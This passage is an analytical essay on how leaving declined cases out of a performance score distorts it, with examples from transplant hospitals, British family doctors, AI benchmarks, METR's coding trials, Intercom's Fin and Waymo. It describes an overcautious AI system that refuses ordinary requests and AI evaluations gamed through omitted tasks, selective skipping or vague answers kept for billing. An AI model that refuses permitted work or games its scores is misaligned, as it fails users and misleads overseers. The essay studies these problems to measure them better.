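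Better evidence may come from Medicare. CMS's *Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model Frequently Asked Questions* describes a payment scheme that scores kidney transplant hospitals partly on the acceptance ratio in half of the country's donation areas. Hospitals in the other half serve as a comparison group. A hospital in the scheme can gain up to $15,000 or lose up to $2,000 per Medicare transplant. In its 2026 rule, CMS dropped a requirement that hospitals review declined offers with the affected patients.

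*Outcomes for Patients With a Deceased Donor Kidney Offer* reports that candidates who died waiting for a kidney had received a median of 25 offers. Some of those kidneys were surely unsuitable for them. The ratio can show that a programme refuses more offers than others, but not which refusals were mistakes. If programmes across the country are too cautious, a cautious programme will also look normal.

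### Family doctors who could exclude patients

British family doctors could change their denominators more directly. In 2004 the National Health Service began paying practices partly according to the share of their patients who met targets, such as controlled blood pressure for people with diabetes. Under a rule called *exception reporting*, doctors could take a patient out of the calculation if, for example, the patient was terminally ill, refused treatment or had ignored three invitations. Without the rule, doctors could have earned more by pressing treatment on people it wouldn't help. But it also let practices drop patients just because those patients had missed a target.

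In *Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians* (2008), Tim Doran and co-authors counted exclusions at 8,105 practices, 96% of those in England. In the year to March 2006, the median practice excluded 5.3% of patients. Doctors excluded more people from targets for treatment and its results than from targets for routine checks. The researchers estimated that exclusions accounted for about 1.5% of the scheme's cost, and found little evidence of widespread gaming.

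Low exclusion rates limit how much gaming could have occurred, but they don't show whether a particular exclusion was justified. The characteristics of patients and practices explained only 2.7% of the variation in exclusion rates. The rest could reflect anything from careful record-keeping to gaming.

In *Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract*, Hugh Gravelle, Matt Sutton and Ada Ma (2010) found that Scottish practices that fell short of an upper payment threshold in the first year tended to exclude more patients in the second than practices that had reached it. Practices below the threshold had something to gain from excluding patients, because payments stopped rising once a practice reached it. The pattern fits gaming better than it fits a difference in patients' health, though weaker practices may also have been learning how to use the exclusion rule.

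Some reasons for declining a case are much easier to audit than others. In a 2012 study of English practices, Doran and co-authors attributed about 41% of exclusions to logistical reasons, such as a patient having just registered, 30% to patients' refusals and 19% to medical grounds. An auditor can confirm a registration date, but the only record of a refusal may be the doctor's own note.

Scotland abandoned the payment scheme in 2016, but England kept it and in 2019 replaced exception reporting with a "personalised care adjustment", which sorts exclusions by five reasons and requires two invitations instead of three. An auditor can learn more from the codes about why a patient is missing from the score, but the practice still decides whom to leave out.

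### Outcomes that nobody sees

One limit of reviewing files is that the agent often wrote them. A surgeon who wants to avoid a patient, for example, can describe her as frail. The auditor can also ask for the referring doctor's notes, but even a complete and honest file can't show how the patient would have fared if the surgeon had operated.

Himabindu Lakkaraju and co-authors (2017) call this the *selective labels problem*, in a paper of that name. Their main example is bail. If a judge releases a defendant, we find out whether he comes back to court, but if the judge keeps him in jail, we never learn whether he would have. It isn't safe to fill the gap with the results of released defendants who have similar records, because the judge may have seen something the records leave out.

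An evaluator can test a prediction rule by using differences in leniency between judges who receive similar cases. Suppose the most lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a stricter one releases 70. To test the rule against the stricter judge, the evaluator takes the lenient judge's 90, removes the 20 whom the rule ranks as riskiest and counts how many of the remaining 70 failed to appear. The lenient judge released all 70, so the evaluator doesn't have to guess any outcomes.

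This works less well for scoring agents. A defendant's return to court probably depends little on which judge released him, but a patient's survival depends a good deal on the surgeon. A bolder surgeon's results would show that someone could have treated the patients a cautious surgeon refused, but not that the cautious surgeon could have.

Following up a declined case has the same weakness. The Alliance's *MPSC Metric* (2023) describes a tool that shows transplant programmes how organs they refused fared in patients elsewhere. This can persuade a programme that it has been too cautious. But those organs went to different patients at other programmes, and the comparison leaves out organs that everyone refused.

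### Sending some declined cases back

The evaluator can have the agent handle a small random sample of the cases it declined, then use the results to estimate how it would have done on the rest.

Suppose 2% of B's 4,000 declined cases go back to it. B succeeds with 28 of these 80, or 35%. Each returned case represents 50 declined ones, so B would have had about 1,400 successes among the 4,000. The estimated pool rate if B had handled everyone is then

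(4,500 + 28 / 0.02) / 10,000 = 59%

with a margin of about four points. Nobody had to judge whether B's reasons were good. The returned cases can also test the reviewers. If B does no better with cases they said it should have accepted than with those they said it was right to refuse, their criteria need changing.

B will recognise a case it has already declined. If returned cases don't affect its score, it may do little for them. If each one counts fifty times, B has a strong incentive to give them far more attention than its ordinary clients get, and the estimate will be too high. A large job-placement firm could receive the cases as new referrals and pass them to different advisers, but this disguise wouldn't work at a hospital with two surgeons.

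The lottery also determines what help 80 people get. If they would otherwise have used the fallback service, which succeeds with 30%, they gain slightly from going back to B. If they would otherwise have seen a specialist who succeeds with 50%, about 12 fewer of them get a good outcome because the evaluator sent them back to B to test it. They should be told about the lottery and be able to refuse, although too many refusals would make the remaining cases unrepresentative.

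No lottery should make a surgeon perform an operation she considers too dangerous. The organiser can list in advance which reasons for declining exempt a case from being returned, and accept that the outcomes of those cases will stay unknown. If a quarter of B's declined cases were exempt and B again succeeded with 35% of the returned ones, its success rate across the pool would be between 55.5% (if it would have failed with all the exempt cases) and 65.5% (if it would have succeeded with all of them). Agents would also have a reason to describe more of their refusals as safety decisions, so reviewers would still have to check a sample of the refusals described that way.

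Random return therefore suits services such as job counselling or tutoring, where a few days' delay does little harm and a poor match can be corrected. It is unsuitable for organ offers, because a kidney deteriorates while hospitals decide who will take it.

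## Applying the designs to AI systems tested on fixed task sets

Because software can be copied, every AI system can attempt every task in a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test tasks. All the systems then have the same case mix, so the evaluator doesn't need to assign tasks at random.

### The same tasks for every system

Running every system on the same tasks is also more precise than a lottery. Suppose agents A and B are now AI systems that solve 64% and 59% of tasks. Under random assignment, reliably detecting that gap took about 1,490 cases each. If both attempt the same tasks, the results per 100 tasks might look like this:

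| | B solves it | B fails it |
|---|---|---|
| A solves it | 54 | 10 |
| A fails it | 5 | 31 |

The whole gap comes from the 15 tasks on which they disagree. The other 85 cancel out, along with the luck of who happened to draw easy ones. If *a* is the share of tasks that only A solves, *b* the share that only B solves, and *d* the difference between them, the evaluator needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*a* + *b* − *d*²) / *d*²

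tasks. Here that is 7.84 × 0.1475 / 0.0025, or about 460, and both systems use the same ones. The saving depends on how far they find the same tasks hard. If A's success on a task told us nothing about B's, they would disagree on about 47 tasks in 100, and the evaluator would need nearly 1,500 again.

In *CliniCARE-Bench*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 16 AI systems on the same 750 cases from hospital records, and they recommend such paired comparisons. The best system got 76.1% right and the next 75.6%. If each system had been tested on a separate sample of 750 cases, the margin of error on that half-point gap would have been more than four points.

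Giving every system the same tasks makes the comparison fair, but the ranking still depends on which tasks the benchmark contains. The 750 cases cover 25 clinical questions. When Chatrath and colleagues compared pairs of systems on single questions, the overall order was reversed in 30% of comparisons. Fourteen of the 16 systems came first or tied for first on at least one question. With only 30 cases per question, some of the reversals were probably due to chance.

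### Where tasks drop out

A benchmark gives the evaluator a complete list of tasks, which makes a full denominator easy to define. But the published score can still leave out some of those tasks.

| Why a task is missing | Who has most control | A rule that limits gaming |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator removes it as broken | Whoever runs the test, often the system's developer | Fix the list before seeing results and use it for every system |
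| The run crashes or times out | Evaluator or system | Repeat runs that failed because of the evaluator's equipment, and grade the rest |
| The system refuses | System | Count it as a failure if the request was harmless |
| The grading program can't read the answer | System | Count it as wrong |
| Nobody publishes the result | Developer | Announce the benchmarks and number of runs in advance |

Repeating a run after a crash gives the system another chance to succeed. If a system succeeds half the time and the evaluator repeats every failed run once, its measured success rate rises to 75%. The evaluator should therefore decide which runs to repeat from the equipment's records, without looking at whether the system succeeded.

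Selective publication is harder to detect, since each published score can have a full denominator. Suppose a developer compares its system with an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks. Its system will score higher on about ten by luck. If the developer publishes only those ten, the system looks consistently better.

### GPT-5's missing 23 tasks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects. A system receives a project's code and a description of a problem, and must write a fix that passes tests it can't see. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (OpenAI, August 2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 74.9% and noted that OpenAI had omitted 23 tasks.

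GPT-5's score of 74.9% on the other 477 tasks means it solved about 357 of them. Its score on the full set would range from about 71.5% if it failed all 23 omitted tasks to about 76.1% if it solved them all.

Claude Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released that month, falls inside this range. It scored 74.5%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.1 Improves Refactoring and Safety, Scores 74.5% SWE-bench Verified* (2025). Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1* says the company used all 500 tasks for its Claude 4 models. To stay ahead, GPT-5 would have needed to solve about 16 of the 23 missing tasks. At its usual rate it would have solved 17, so its lead would probably have survived. But a lead of 0.4 points on 500 tasks is only two tasks, which is too few to show which system was better, whatever the denominator.

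OpenAI said it omitted the 23 tasks because their solutions didn't reliably pass on its infrastructure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* describes the remaining 477 as a fixed subset validated internally. OpenAI also named the omitted tasks, so anyone with a rival's task-by-task results could rescore the rival on the same 477. This looks much less like gaming than changing the list for each model would.

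Such omissions were fairly common, according to *SWE-bench Verified* by Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of AI systems. The group notes that Anthropic used 489 tasks for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but later fixed the problems and ran all 500. Epoch AI itself leaves out 16 tasks, typically because their tests need internet access or their software versions conflict. It calculates that leaving them out could change a score by at most 3.2 points, and expects a far smaller effect because 11 of the 16 had been solved in at least one earlier run. GPT-5 mini's score on another version of the test would have moved only from 59.9% to 59.8%.

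The benchmark has since lost much of its standing for other reasons. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks that its earlier model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of about 82 of them (59.4%). Many of the tests rejected working fixes. Those 82 tasks stayed in the denominator and were probably a bigger problem than the 23 that OpenAI had left out.

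OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some task descriptions or official fixes, which meant the models had seen them in training. A full denominator does not protect against this. OpenAI stopped reporting the score, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Looking for broken tasks

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice after estimating in a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks were broken too. Evaluators have to remove some tasks, but the way they search for them can favour one system.

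Suppose systems A and B each solve 400 of 500 tasks. A's developer checks only the 100 tasks that A failed, finds 40 with faulty tests and removes them. A now scores 400 out of 460, or 87%. B had passed 20 of the removed tasks, perhaps because it happened to choose function names that the tests required. B's score is therefore 380 out of 460, or 83%, and A leads by four points even though every removal was justified.

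OpenAI chose its 138 tasks from those that o3 had trouble solving, but it used the audit to judge the benchmark and didn't recalculate scores. A developer that wants to correct scores should check every task, or a random sample of them, including tasks its system passed. In the SWE-Bench Pro audit, for 9.4% of the tasks, the most common judgment among human reviewers was that the tests were too weak, so an incomplete fix could pass. Checking only the tasks a system failed would tend to miss these cases.

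The later audit also had a better review procedure. Five engineers examined each task flagged by an automated filter, and formed a view from the description, tests and official solution before consulting the filter's analysis or records of AI attempts. They judged 249 of the 731 public tasks broken, while AI agents and a researcher, working in parallel, judged 200 broken. An evaluator who removed broken tasks would therefore have to say whose judgement they used, and could publish scores with each list removed.

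### Accuracy on attempted questions

A system can also reduce the denominator itself by declining to answer. Its accuracy on the questions it attempts is the accepted-case rate, and its accuracy on all questions, with each non-answer counted as an error, is the pool rate. The ranking of systems can differ between the two rates, as it did for GPT-5 and the Simple Rules on ovarian masses.

A *risk–coverage curve* shows both quantities at once by plotting the error rate on attempted questions against the share attempted. To draw it, the evaluator ranks a system's answers by confidence, starts with the most confident and gradually adds the rest. Suppose systems X and Y each answer 1,000 questions:

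| Share attempted | X's errors among attempted | X's right answers | Y's errors among attempted | Y's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 380 | 20% | 320 |
| 70% | 11% | 620 | 22% | 545 |
| 100% | 26% | 740 | 24% | 760 |

Y is slightly better if the system must answer every question. But X's confidence predicts its errors much more accurately than Y's does, so X is the better choice if a person can handle the 300 questions on which it is least confident. A stated penalty for errors would lead each system to stop answering at some point along its curve.

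Accuracy on attempted questions doesn't show how many a system skipped, so X could score 95% while leaving 600 questions unanswered. Accuracy on all questions counts skipped questions the same as wrong answers, a weakness already seen in the ovarian-mass study. At 70% coverage, X would score 62%, the same as a system that answered every question and got 380 wrong.

The curve doesn't show which questions each system skipped. At 70% coverage, X and Y have each skipped 300 questions, but not necessarily the same 300, so the comparison is no longer paired. The evaluator could restrict the comparison to questions that both attempted, but most of those would be easy for both systems.

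A useful curve also requires confidence ratings that vary and track accuracy. Systems in CliniCARE-Bench stated their confidence in each verdict, and Chatrath and colleagues found that the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from about 5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 to 26 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The three Gemini systems used only a few distinct confidence values, so their curves would have a few widely spaced points.

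### Medical cases without a verdict

CliniCARE-Bench combines a full denominator with credit for justified caution. Each system searches a patient's records to answer a question such as whether the patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It can answer yes or no, or give one of two indeterminate verdicts, one for missing data and one for medically ambiguous cases. A missing or unreadable verdict counts as incorrect.

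That rule removes any benefit from producing garbled output on a hard case. Chatrath and colleagues also report a stricter measure, which covers only runs with readable reports and counts a verdict only if the system reached it without a forbidden shortcut, such as inferring a diagnosis from a billing code alone. We can use their figures to calculate ordinary accuracy on runs with readable reports. For nearly every system, it is within 0.1 points of accuracy on all 750 cases, so the rule made almost no difference to these results.

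The indeterminate verdicts matter more because a system gets credit for one only when the records can't settle the question. It therefore can't earn points by declining hard but answerable cases. All 16 systems erred more toward answering than declining. They gave a definite answer in 21 to 55% of the cases that called for an indeterminate one, and wrongly declined to give one in 7 to 17% of the others.

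The main weakness is the answer key, which three AI systems set by voting on the correct verdict for each case. They received more detailed instructions than the systems under test. One of the three ran GPT-5.5 and another ran Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both models were also tested. GPT-5.5 came first by half a point, which is a small lead given that it helped write the key. Clinicians agreed with the key in 64 of 70 sampled cases, but they had read the three systems' reports first.

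### When the evaluator declines to score

Sometimes the evaluator has too little evidence to score a case. This can easily happen when a system acts over many steps, because its choices affect which situations arise in the test. If the system never enters a situation, the evaluator learns nothing about how it would behave there.

Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, propose a "claim-safe" protocol for such tests. The evaluator fixes the minimum evidence for a score in advance and declines to score anything that falls short. It then publishes how many cases it had scheduled, how many passed each check and how many it scored, with two success rates:

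- The *conditional* rate is the share of correct results among the cases with enough evidence.
- The *operational* rate is the share of correct, usable results among all scheduled cases.

They tried the protocol on a simulated decision-making system with 24 components, each under three levels of demand, and planted faults in the 72 combinations to see whether the evaluator would detect them. They excluded 17 combinations that had too little evidence from normal operation and one more that failed a second check, which left 54.

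| Share of normal activity the fault was meant to affect | Faults detected | Conditional rate | Operational rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17 | 31% | 24% |
| 50% | 37 | 69% | 51% |
| 95% | 54 | 100% | 75% |

These results are for faults placed at random within a component. In the last row, the conditional rate alone would suggest that the evaluator catches every large fault, but the evaluator could not assess a quarter of the combinations.

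The evidence for the protocol comes from one simulator, and Zhu and Chang warn against using their thresholds elsewhere. They also note that the evaluator may decline mostly rare situations, which would leave failures that affect few users unmeasured. A single operational rate can't show this, so they recommend listing the unscored cases by type.

### Skipped questions in forecasting contests

Organizers of forecasting contests have to decide how to score skipped questions. ForecastBench, a contest for AI systems run by the Forecasting Research Institute, releases 500 questions about future events every two weeks (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*). Participants submit probabilities, and scoring starts from the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores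 are better.

*The Copier Line*, by the independent analyst Dominus (2026), describes the rules as of August 2026. A system needs forecasts for at least 95% of questions to appear on the leaderboard, and the organisers enter a 50% forecast for any that are missing. A 50% forecast always gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who believes an event has probability *p*, and reports it, expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is never above 0.25, so they can't expect to gain by skipping.

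However, an overconfident system could gain by leaving questions blank. If it gives 90% to events that happen half the time, its average score on them is 0.41, and leaving them blank would improve that to 0.25. The allowance limits this gain, as the 95% rule does in American schools, because the system can leave at most 25 questions blank in a round of 500.

Participants who enter different rounds answer different questions, so ForecastBench also adjusts for difficulty. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, where the current price or crowd forecast gives a probability. For these, the organisers subtract the market's Brier score from the participant's. Suppose the market gives an event 90%, a participant gives it 80%, and it doesn't happen. The market scores 0.81 and the participant 0.64, so the participant's adjusted score is −0.17, which is better than the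 market's adjusted score of zero. ForecastBench uses the crowd forecast here to measure difficulty, not to replace skipped answers.

This adjustment matters for comparisons with people. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, answered one set of questions in July 2024, and AI systems have since answered different questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that the comparison is extrapolated rather than head-to-head. The objection is reasonable, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services.

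Dominus tested the adjustment on about 423,000 forecasts and found that the adjusted score still depends on which questions a forecaster answers. When the market's error on a question rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two-thirds of a unit, so forecasters look better on questions where the market's error is large. They also do better, relative to the market, when its price is close to 50%, and anyone can see the price in advance. The 95% rule prevents participants from gaining by answering only those questions. For the superforecasters, though, correcting for their mix of questions changed the adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

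The forecasting site Metaculus lets people skip as many questions as they like. Its *Scores FAQ* explains that a participant's tournament rank depends on the sum of their Peer scores, which measure how much better or worse they did than the average of the other forecasters on each question. A skipped question scores zero, so it counts as an average performance, which is usually worse than the crowd's combined forecast.

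Suppose one participant answers 100 questions with an average Peer score of 5, and another answers only 20, with an average of 15. The second would win on average score, but the first wins on total score, 500 to 300, and earns almost three times as much because prizes are proportional to the square of the total. Under total scoring, a participant gains by answering any question on which it expects to beat the others' average and skipping the rest. Scoring this way is much like crediting a declined case with the fallback outcome.

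### Requests an AI system should refuse

Counting refusals as failures assumes that the system ought to attempt every task. If someone asks for help poisoning a water supply, that rule rewards the system for complying. Suppose three systems receive 900 ordinary requests and 100 harmful ones:

| System | Refusals counted as failures in one pool | Ordinary requests done well | Harmful requests refused |
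|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 86.0% | 95.0% | 95% |
| Compliant | 94.5% | 95.0% | 10% |
| Overcautious | 66.5% | 73.9% | 100% |

The compliant system ranks first when all requests are scored in a single pool, because it helps with 90 harmful requests. Scoring harmful and ordinary requests separately shows that it is no better than the careful system at ordinary work and much worse at refusing harmful requests. Dropping refusals from the denominator wouldn't solve the problem, because it would also remove the penalty for the overcautious system's 200 refusals of ordinary requests.

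There is still a case for a single pool. Many requests, such as a nurse's question about the lethal dose of a drug, are hard to classify, and even a well-meant refusal doesn't help someone with a legitimate need. Separate pools also give influence to whoever sorts the requests. A developer could label tasks as harmful because its system does badly on them, much as Texas schools moved weak pupils to a test that didn't count.

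These are good reasons not to let the developer sort the requests, but they don't justify rewarding compliance. Independent reviewers can sort the requests before any system runs and report the disputed ones separately. They can also pair each harmful request with a similar-looking harmless one and put the harmless one in the ordinary pool, where a refusal counts as a failure. A system that refuses anything mentioning poison would then lose points.

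The evaluator should publish separate rates for helping users who intend harm and refusing users with legitimate requests, because any combined score depends on how much worse it is to help a poisoner than to turn away a nurse.

A test of what a system *could* do needs a different rule for counting refusals. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how dangerous a system would be if someone got around its refusals, and the system solves 20 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 10 and refuses 70. The outcomes of the refused tasks are unknown, so the evaluator can conclude only that the system could solve between 20% and 90% of the tasks. Counting the refusals as failures would put its ability at 20%, and counting them as successes for safety wouldn't measure ability. To narrow the range, the evaluator would need the developer to provide a version that doesn't refuse.

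## Applying the designs to AI systems in use

Every system can attempt the same benchmark task, but a person who asks for career advice can follow only one adviser's plan. A second system could answer the same request in the background, and reviewers could compare the two replies, but nobody would find out how the person would have done with the second system's advice. To compare outcomes in real use, an evaluator therefore needs random assignment again, which takes more cases than giving every system the same tasks.

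Results also arrive late. A program can grade a benchmark answer in seconds, but it may take a year to see whether a system's advice led to a lasting job, and the developer may have replaced the system by then. There is also no fixed list of cases at the start. Users choose which tasks to give a system, and its *operator*, the business or public body that runs it, can choose which customers or places it serves.

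### Software developers who held tasks back

METR's trials of AI coding tools ran into this last problem. Experienced open-source developers submitted tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and a lottery decided for each task whether they could use AI. In the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, AI made the work slower. A second trial began that August with newer tools. Ten developers returned and 47 joined, and together they provided data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these results:

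| Developers | Time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero. METR also considers the later figures unreliable, mainly because developers chose which tasks to submit for random assignment. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks back because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Other developers refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to risk a slow task.

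The lottery was fair, but it covered only the tasks that developers submitted. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of them and 60% on the other 40, or 30% overall. If the developer does not submit 20 of those 40, the estimated saving will be 22.5%, and including more developers who do the same will not correct it.

Selection continued after random assignment because some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI. One finished none of those tasks. Suppose each group gets 20 tasks that take two hours without AI and 20 that take 20 hours, and AI halves both times. If developers finish every task, the averages are 11 hours without AI and 5.5 with it. If they abandon ten of the 20-hour tasks in the group without AI, that group's average of finished tasks falls to eight hours, and the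 apparent saving shrinks from 50% to 31%.

Intention-to-treat scoring would normally account for abandoned tasks, but it can't here because an unfinished task has no completion time. The evaluator could instead choose an outcome that exists for every task, such as whether the developer finished it within two weeks.

METR thinks its estimates probably understate the benefit of AI because of the withheld tasks, but other problems could bias the estimates in either direction. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some produced work of different quality with AI than without it.

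METR lists six options. Researchers could set the tasks themselves, which would fix the pool of tasks but make them less realistic than people's own work. They could randomise developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers could then no longer hold back individual tasks, but more people would refuse to join, and the trial would be worse at detecting an effect. Shorter and more intensive trials, perhaps with higher pay, might persuade more people to comply. The other three options are questionnaires, records of how people use AI in ordinary work, and tests of AI systems working alone.

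METR has since tried the questionnaire, surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 (METR, 2026). They typically said that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. These figures are hard to trust because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and developers in the early 2025 trial had overestimated the time AI saved them by 40 percentage points.

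Usage records have a different weakness, which is that they cover only tasks that someone chose to give to AI. METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 transcripts from seven staff members and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated speedups ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, but given how the tasks were selected, this is close to an accepted-case score. Epoch AI, which made a similar estimate from code changes, adds that people use AI to write some code that they would never have written by hand. Counting all the hours that code would have taken therefore exaggerates the gain. Kwa (2026) infers from an eightfold rise in the code merged at Anthropic that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output there, though he notes that some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

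None of these methods replaces random assignment, but the value of random assignment depends on which tasks are in the pool. Researchers could draw tasks from a project's existing list of open issues and only then decide at random which ones allow AI. Developers would spend some paid hours on work they consider unimportant. They could still refuse a task, but the refusal would be recorded.

### Getting paid when the customer goes quiet

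The operator has a more direct financial interest in which cases count when a business pays for its AI system by results. Intercom, a customer-service software company, charges $0.99 for each conversation that its AI system Fin resolves. Sher sets out the company's definitions in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*:

| What happens | Does Intercom charge? |
|---|---|
| The customer says the answer helped | Yes |
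| The customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help | Yes |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | No |
| The customer asks for a person | Usually not |
| The customer asks for a person, Fin is set to collect details first, and the customer goes quiet | Yes |
| Fin hands over because the business's own procedure tells it to | Yes |
| The customer later returns to the same conversation for more help | Intercom removes the charge for the resolution |

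The second row covers both customers who got what they needed and customers who gave up. Intercom says that a frustrated customer who leaves counts as an "assumed resolution" unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation over. Fin's website gives the same definition for businesses that use Fin with another company's helpdesk software.

Suppose Fin handles 1,000 conversations. In 300 the customer confirms that the answer helped, in another 300 the customer leaves without saying whether it did, and the other 400 go to a person. Fin's resolution rate is 60%, and the business pays $594. If a follow-up survey finds that half of the customers who left without saying still had their problem, Fin resolved only 450 conversations, or 45%, and the business paid $1.32 for each.

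Intercom gains nothing when Fin declines hard cases, since its income depends on the number of resolutions and not on the resolution rate. The danger is that Fin will keep cases it should hand over, because a handover usually earns Intercom nothing, while a vague answer earns $0.99 if the customer stops asking. Some of the billing rules reduce this danger. For example, Intercom doesn't charge when a clarifying question gets no reply. The refund rule also helps, but it mentions only customers who return to the same conversation, so it may not cover someone who phones the next day or starts a new chat. The business can also cancel its contract, but it has to notice the problem first.

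Businesses can also change the pool of cases. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design* (2025), a discussion on Intercom's user forum, one Intercom customer reports a confirmed resolution rate of almost 30% after filtering out people whose requests Fin couldn't handle. Filtering is sensible because those people reach a human sooner, but it can also raise the resolution rate without improving Fin's answers. If Fin resolved 600 of 1,000 customers' requests and the other 400 customers needed a person, filtering out 200 of those 400 would raise its rate from 60% to 75%. Two businesses' rates therefore can't show whose AI system works better unless both count everyone who contacted them.

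A business could find out what silence means by contacting a random sample of the people who left, as the French researchers did with job seekers who had dropped off the unemployment register. It would have to do this itself or hire someone other than Intercom.

### Matching Waymo's miles

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, decides where and when its cars operate. It compares their crash rate with that of human drivers, so whether the comparison is fair depends on which human driving it uses. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over 271 million miles up to June 2026, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77.

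The benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic data for the counties where Waymo operates. It covers passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Waymo then weights each part of a county by how much its own cars drive there:

benchmark = sum over all areas of (area's share of Waymo's miles × human crash rate in that area)

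Suppose human drivers have six crashes per million miles in the city centre and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving in the centre and has three crashes per million miles looks 7% worse than this average. But human drivers with the fleet's mix of areas would have 5.2, so the fleet's crash rate is 42% lower than theirs. Weighting by area would also set a stricter benchmark for a fleet that moved to the suburbs.

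The traffic figures behind the main comparison are yearly averages, so Waymo couldn't match the benchmark for time of day. This probably makes Waymo's cars look worse, because crashes are more frequent overnight and the share of their driving done then is four times the average human driver's. Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) describes a separate study that matched hours and days as well as places. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars were in 359 fewer injury crashes than expected from the benchmark, and 53% of that difference arose between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

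Other mismatches favour Waymo. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, points out that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. A passenger who can't get a Waymo might take an ordinary taxi, so the benchmark isn't quite the fallback outcome. Waymo says there are no public data good enough to compare its cars with taxi drivers. Waymo's cars are sometimes empty, which leaves fewer people to be hurt. But Waymo notes that crashes in which an airbag inflated, which don't depend on passengers, fell by about as much.

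An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, supports the general finding. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The reduction in San Francisco was only 35%, whereas Waymo's page shows 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two sources count different crashes over different periods, so the gap doesn't mean either is wrong. The institute could calculate a rate only because Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. American companies must report crashes but not miles, so a company with a poor record could keep its mileage, the denominator, secret.

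Waymo has left freeways out of its comparison because, it says, its cars had not driven enough miles on them. The comparison therefore couldn't reveal the problem that stopped Waymo's freeway service in November 2026. Three cars drove into a closed construction zone on November 5, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11. The company then suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

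This was the second pause that year. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) describes an earlier one from May to July, partly for the same reason. Waymo says the latest construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so even a crash rate that included freeways would not have counted them. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the state wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the ban.

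The pause changes the pool of trips. Some passengers will now go by human-driven car, and others will take a longer Waymo ride on ordinary streets. Suppose Waymo's cars have 0.7 injury crashes per million miles on streets and 0.5 on freeways, and a trip is ten miles by freeway or 12 by street. For the passengers who stay with Waymo, the pause raises expected injury crashes per million trips from 5 to 8.4. These passengers are less safe than before, though they may still be safer than in a human-driven car. The published street rate stays at 0.7, far below the human benchmark.

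An evaluator who scored trips instead of miles would see this change. The pool would be every ride passengers requested, defined by start, destination and time. A car that chose a quieter route would get credit, since choosing a safe route is part of driving well. If Waymo declined a trip, the evaluator would count the outcome of the ride the passenger took instead.

A lottery that assigns willing passengers to a driverless car or a human-driven taxi could replace the human benchmark. If taxi drivers crash as often as the benchmark implies, fewer than 4 million miles with each kind of car would probably be enough to detect the difference in injury crashes. Detecting a difference in serious injuries would take many more miles because they are much rarer.

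### Doctors who know that the AI has held back

When an AI system declines a case, the person who takes over may perform differently than they would have without the system. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 259 American hospital clinicians. Each read nine case descriptions based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem, and decided which of three treatments to give. The condition's three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease called COPD, and a patient can have several at once.

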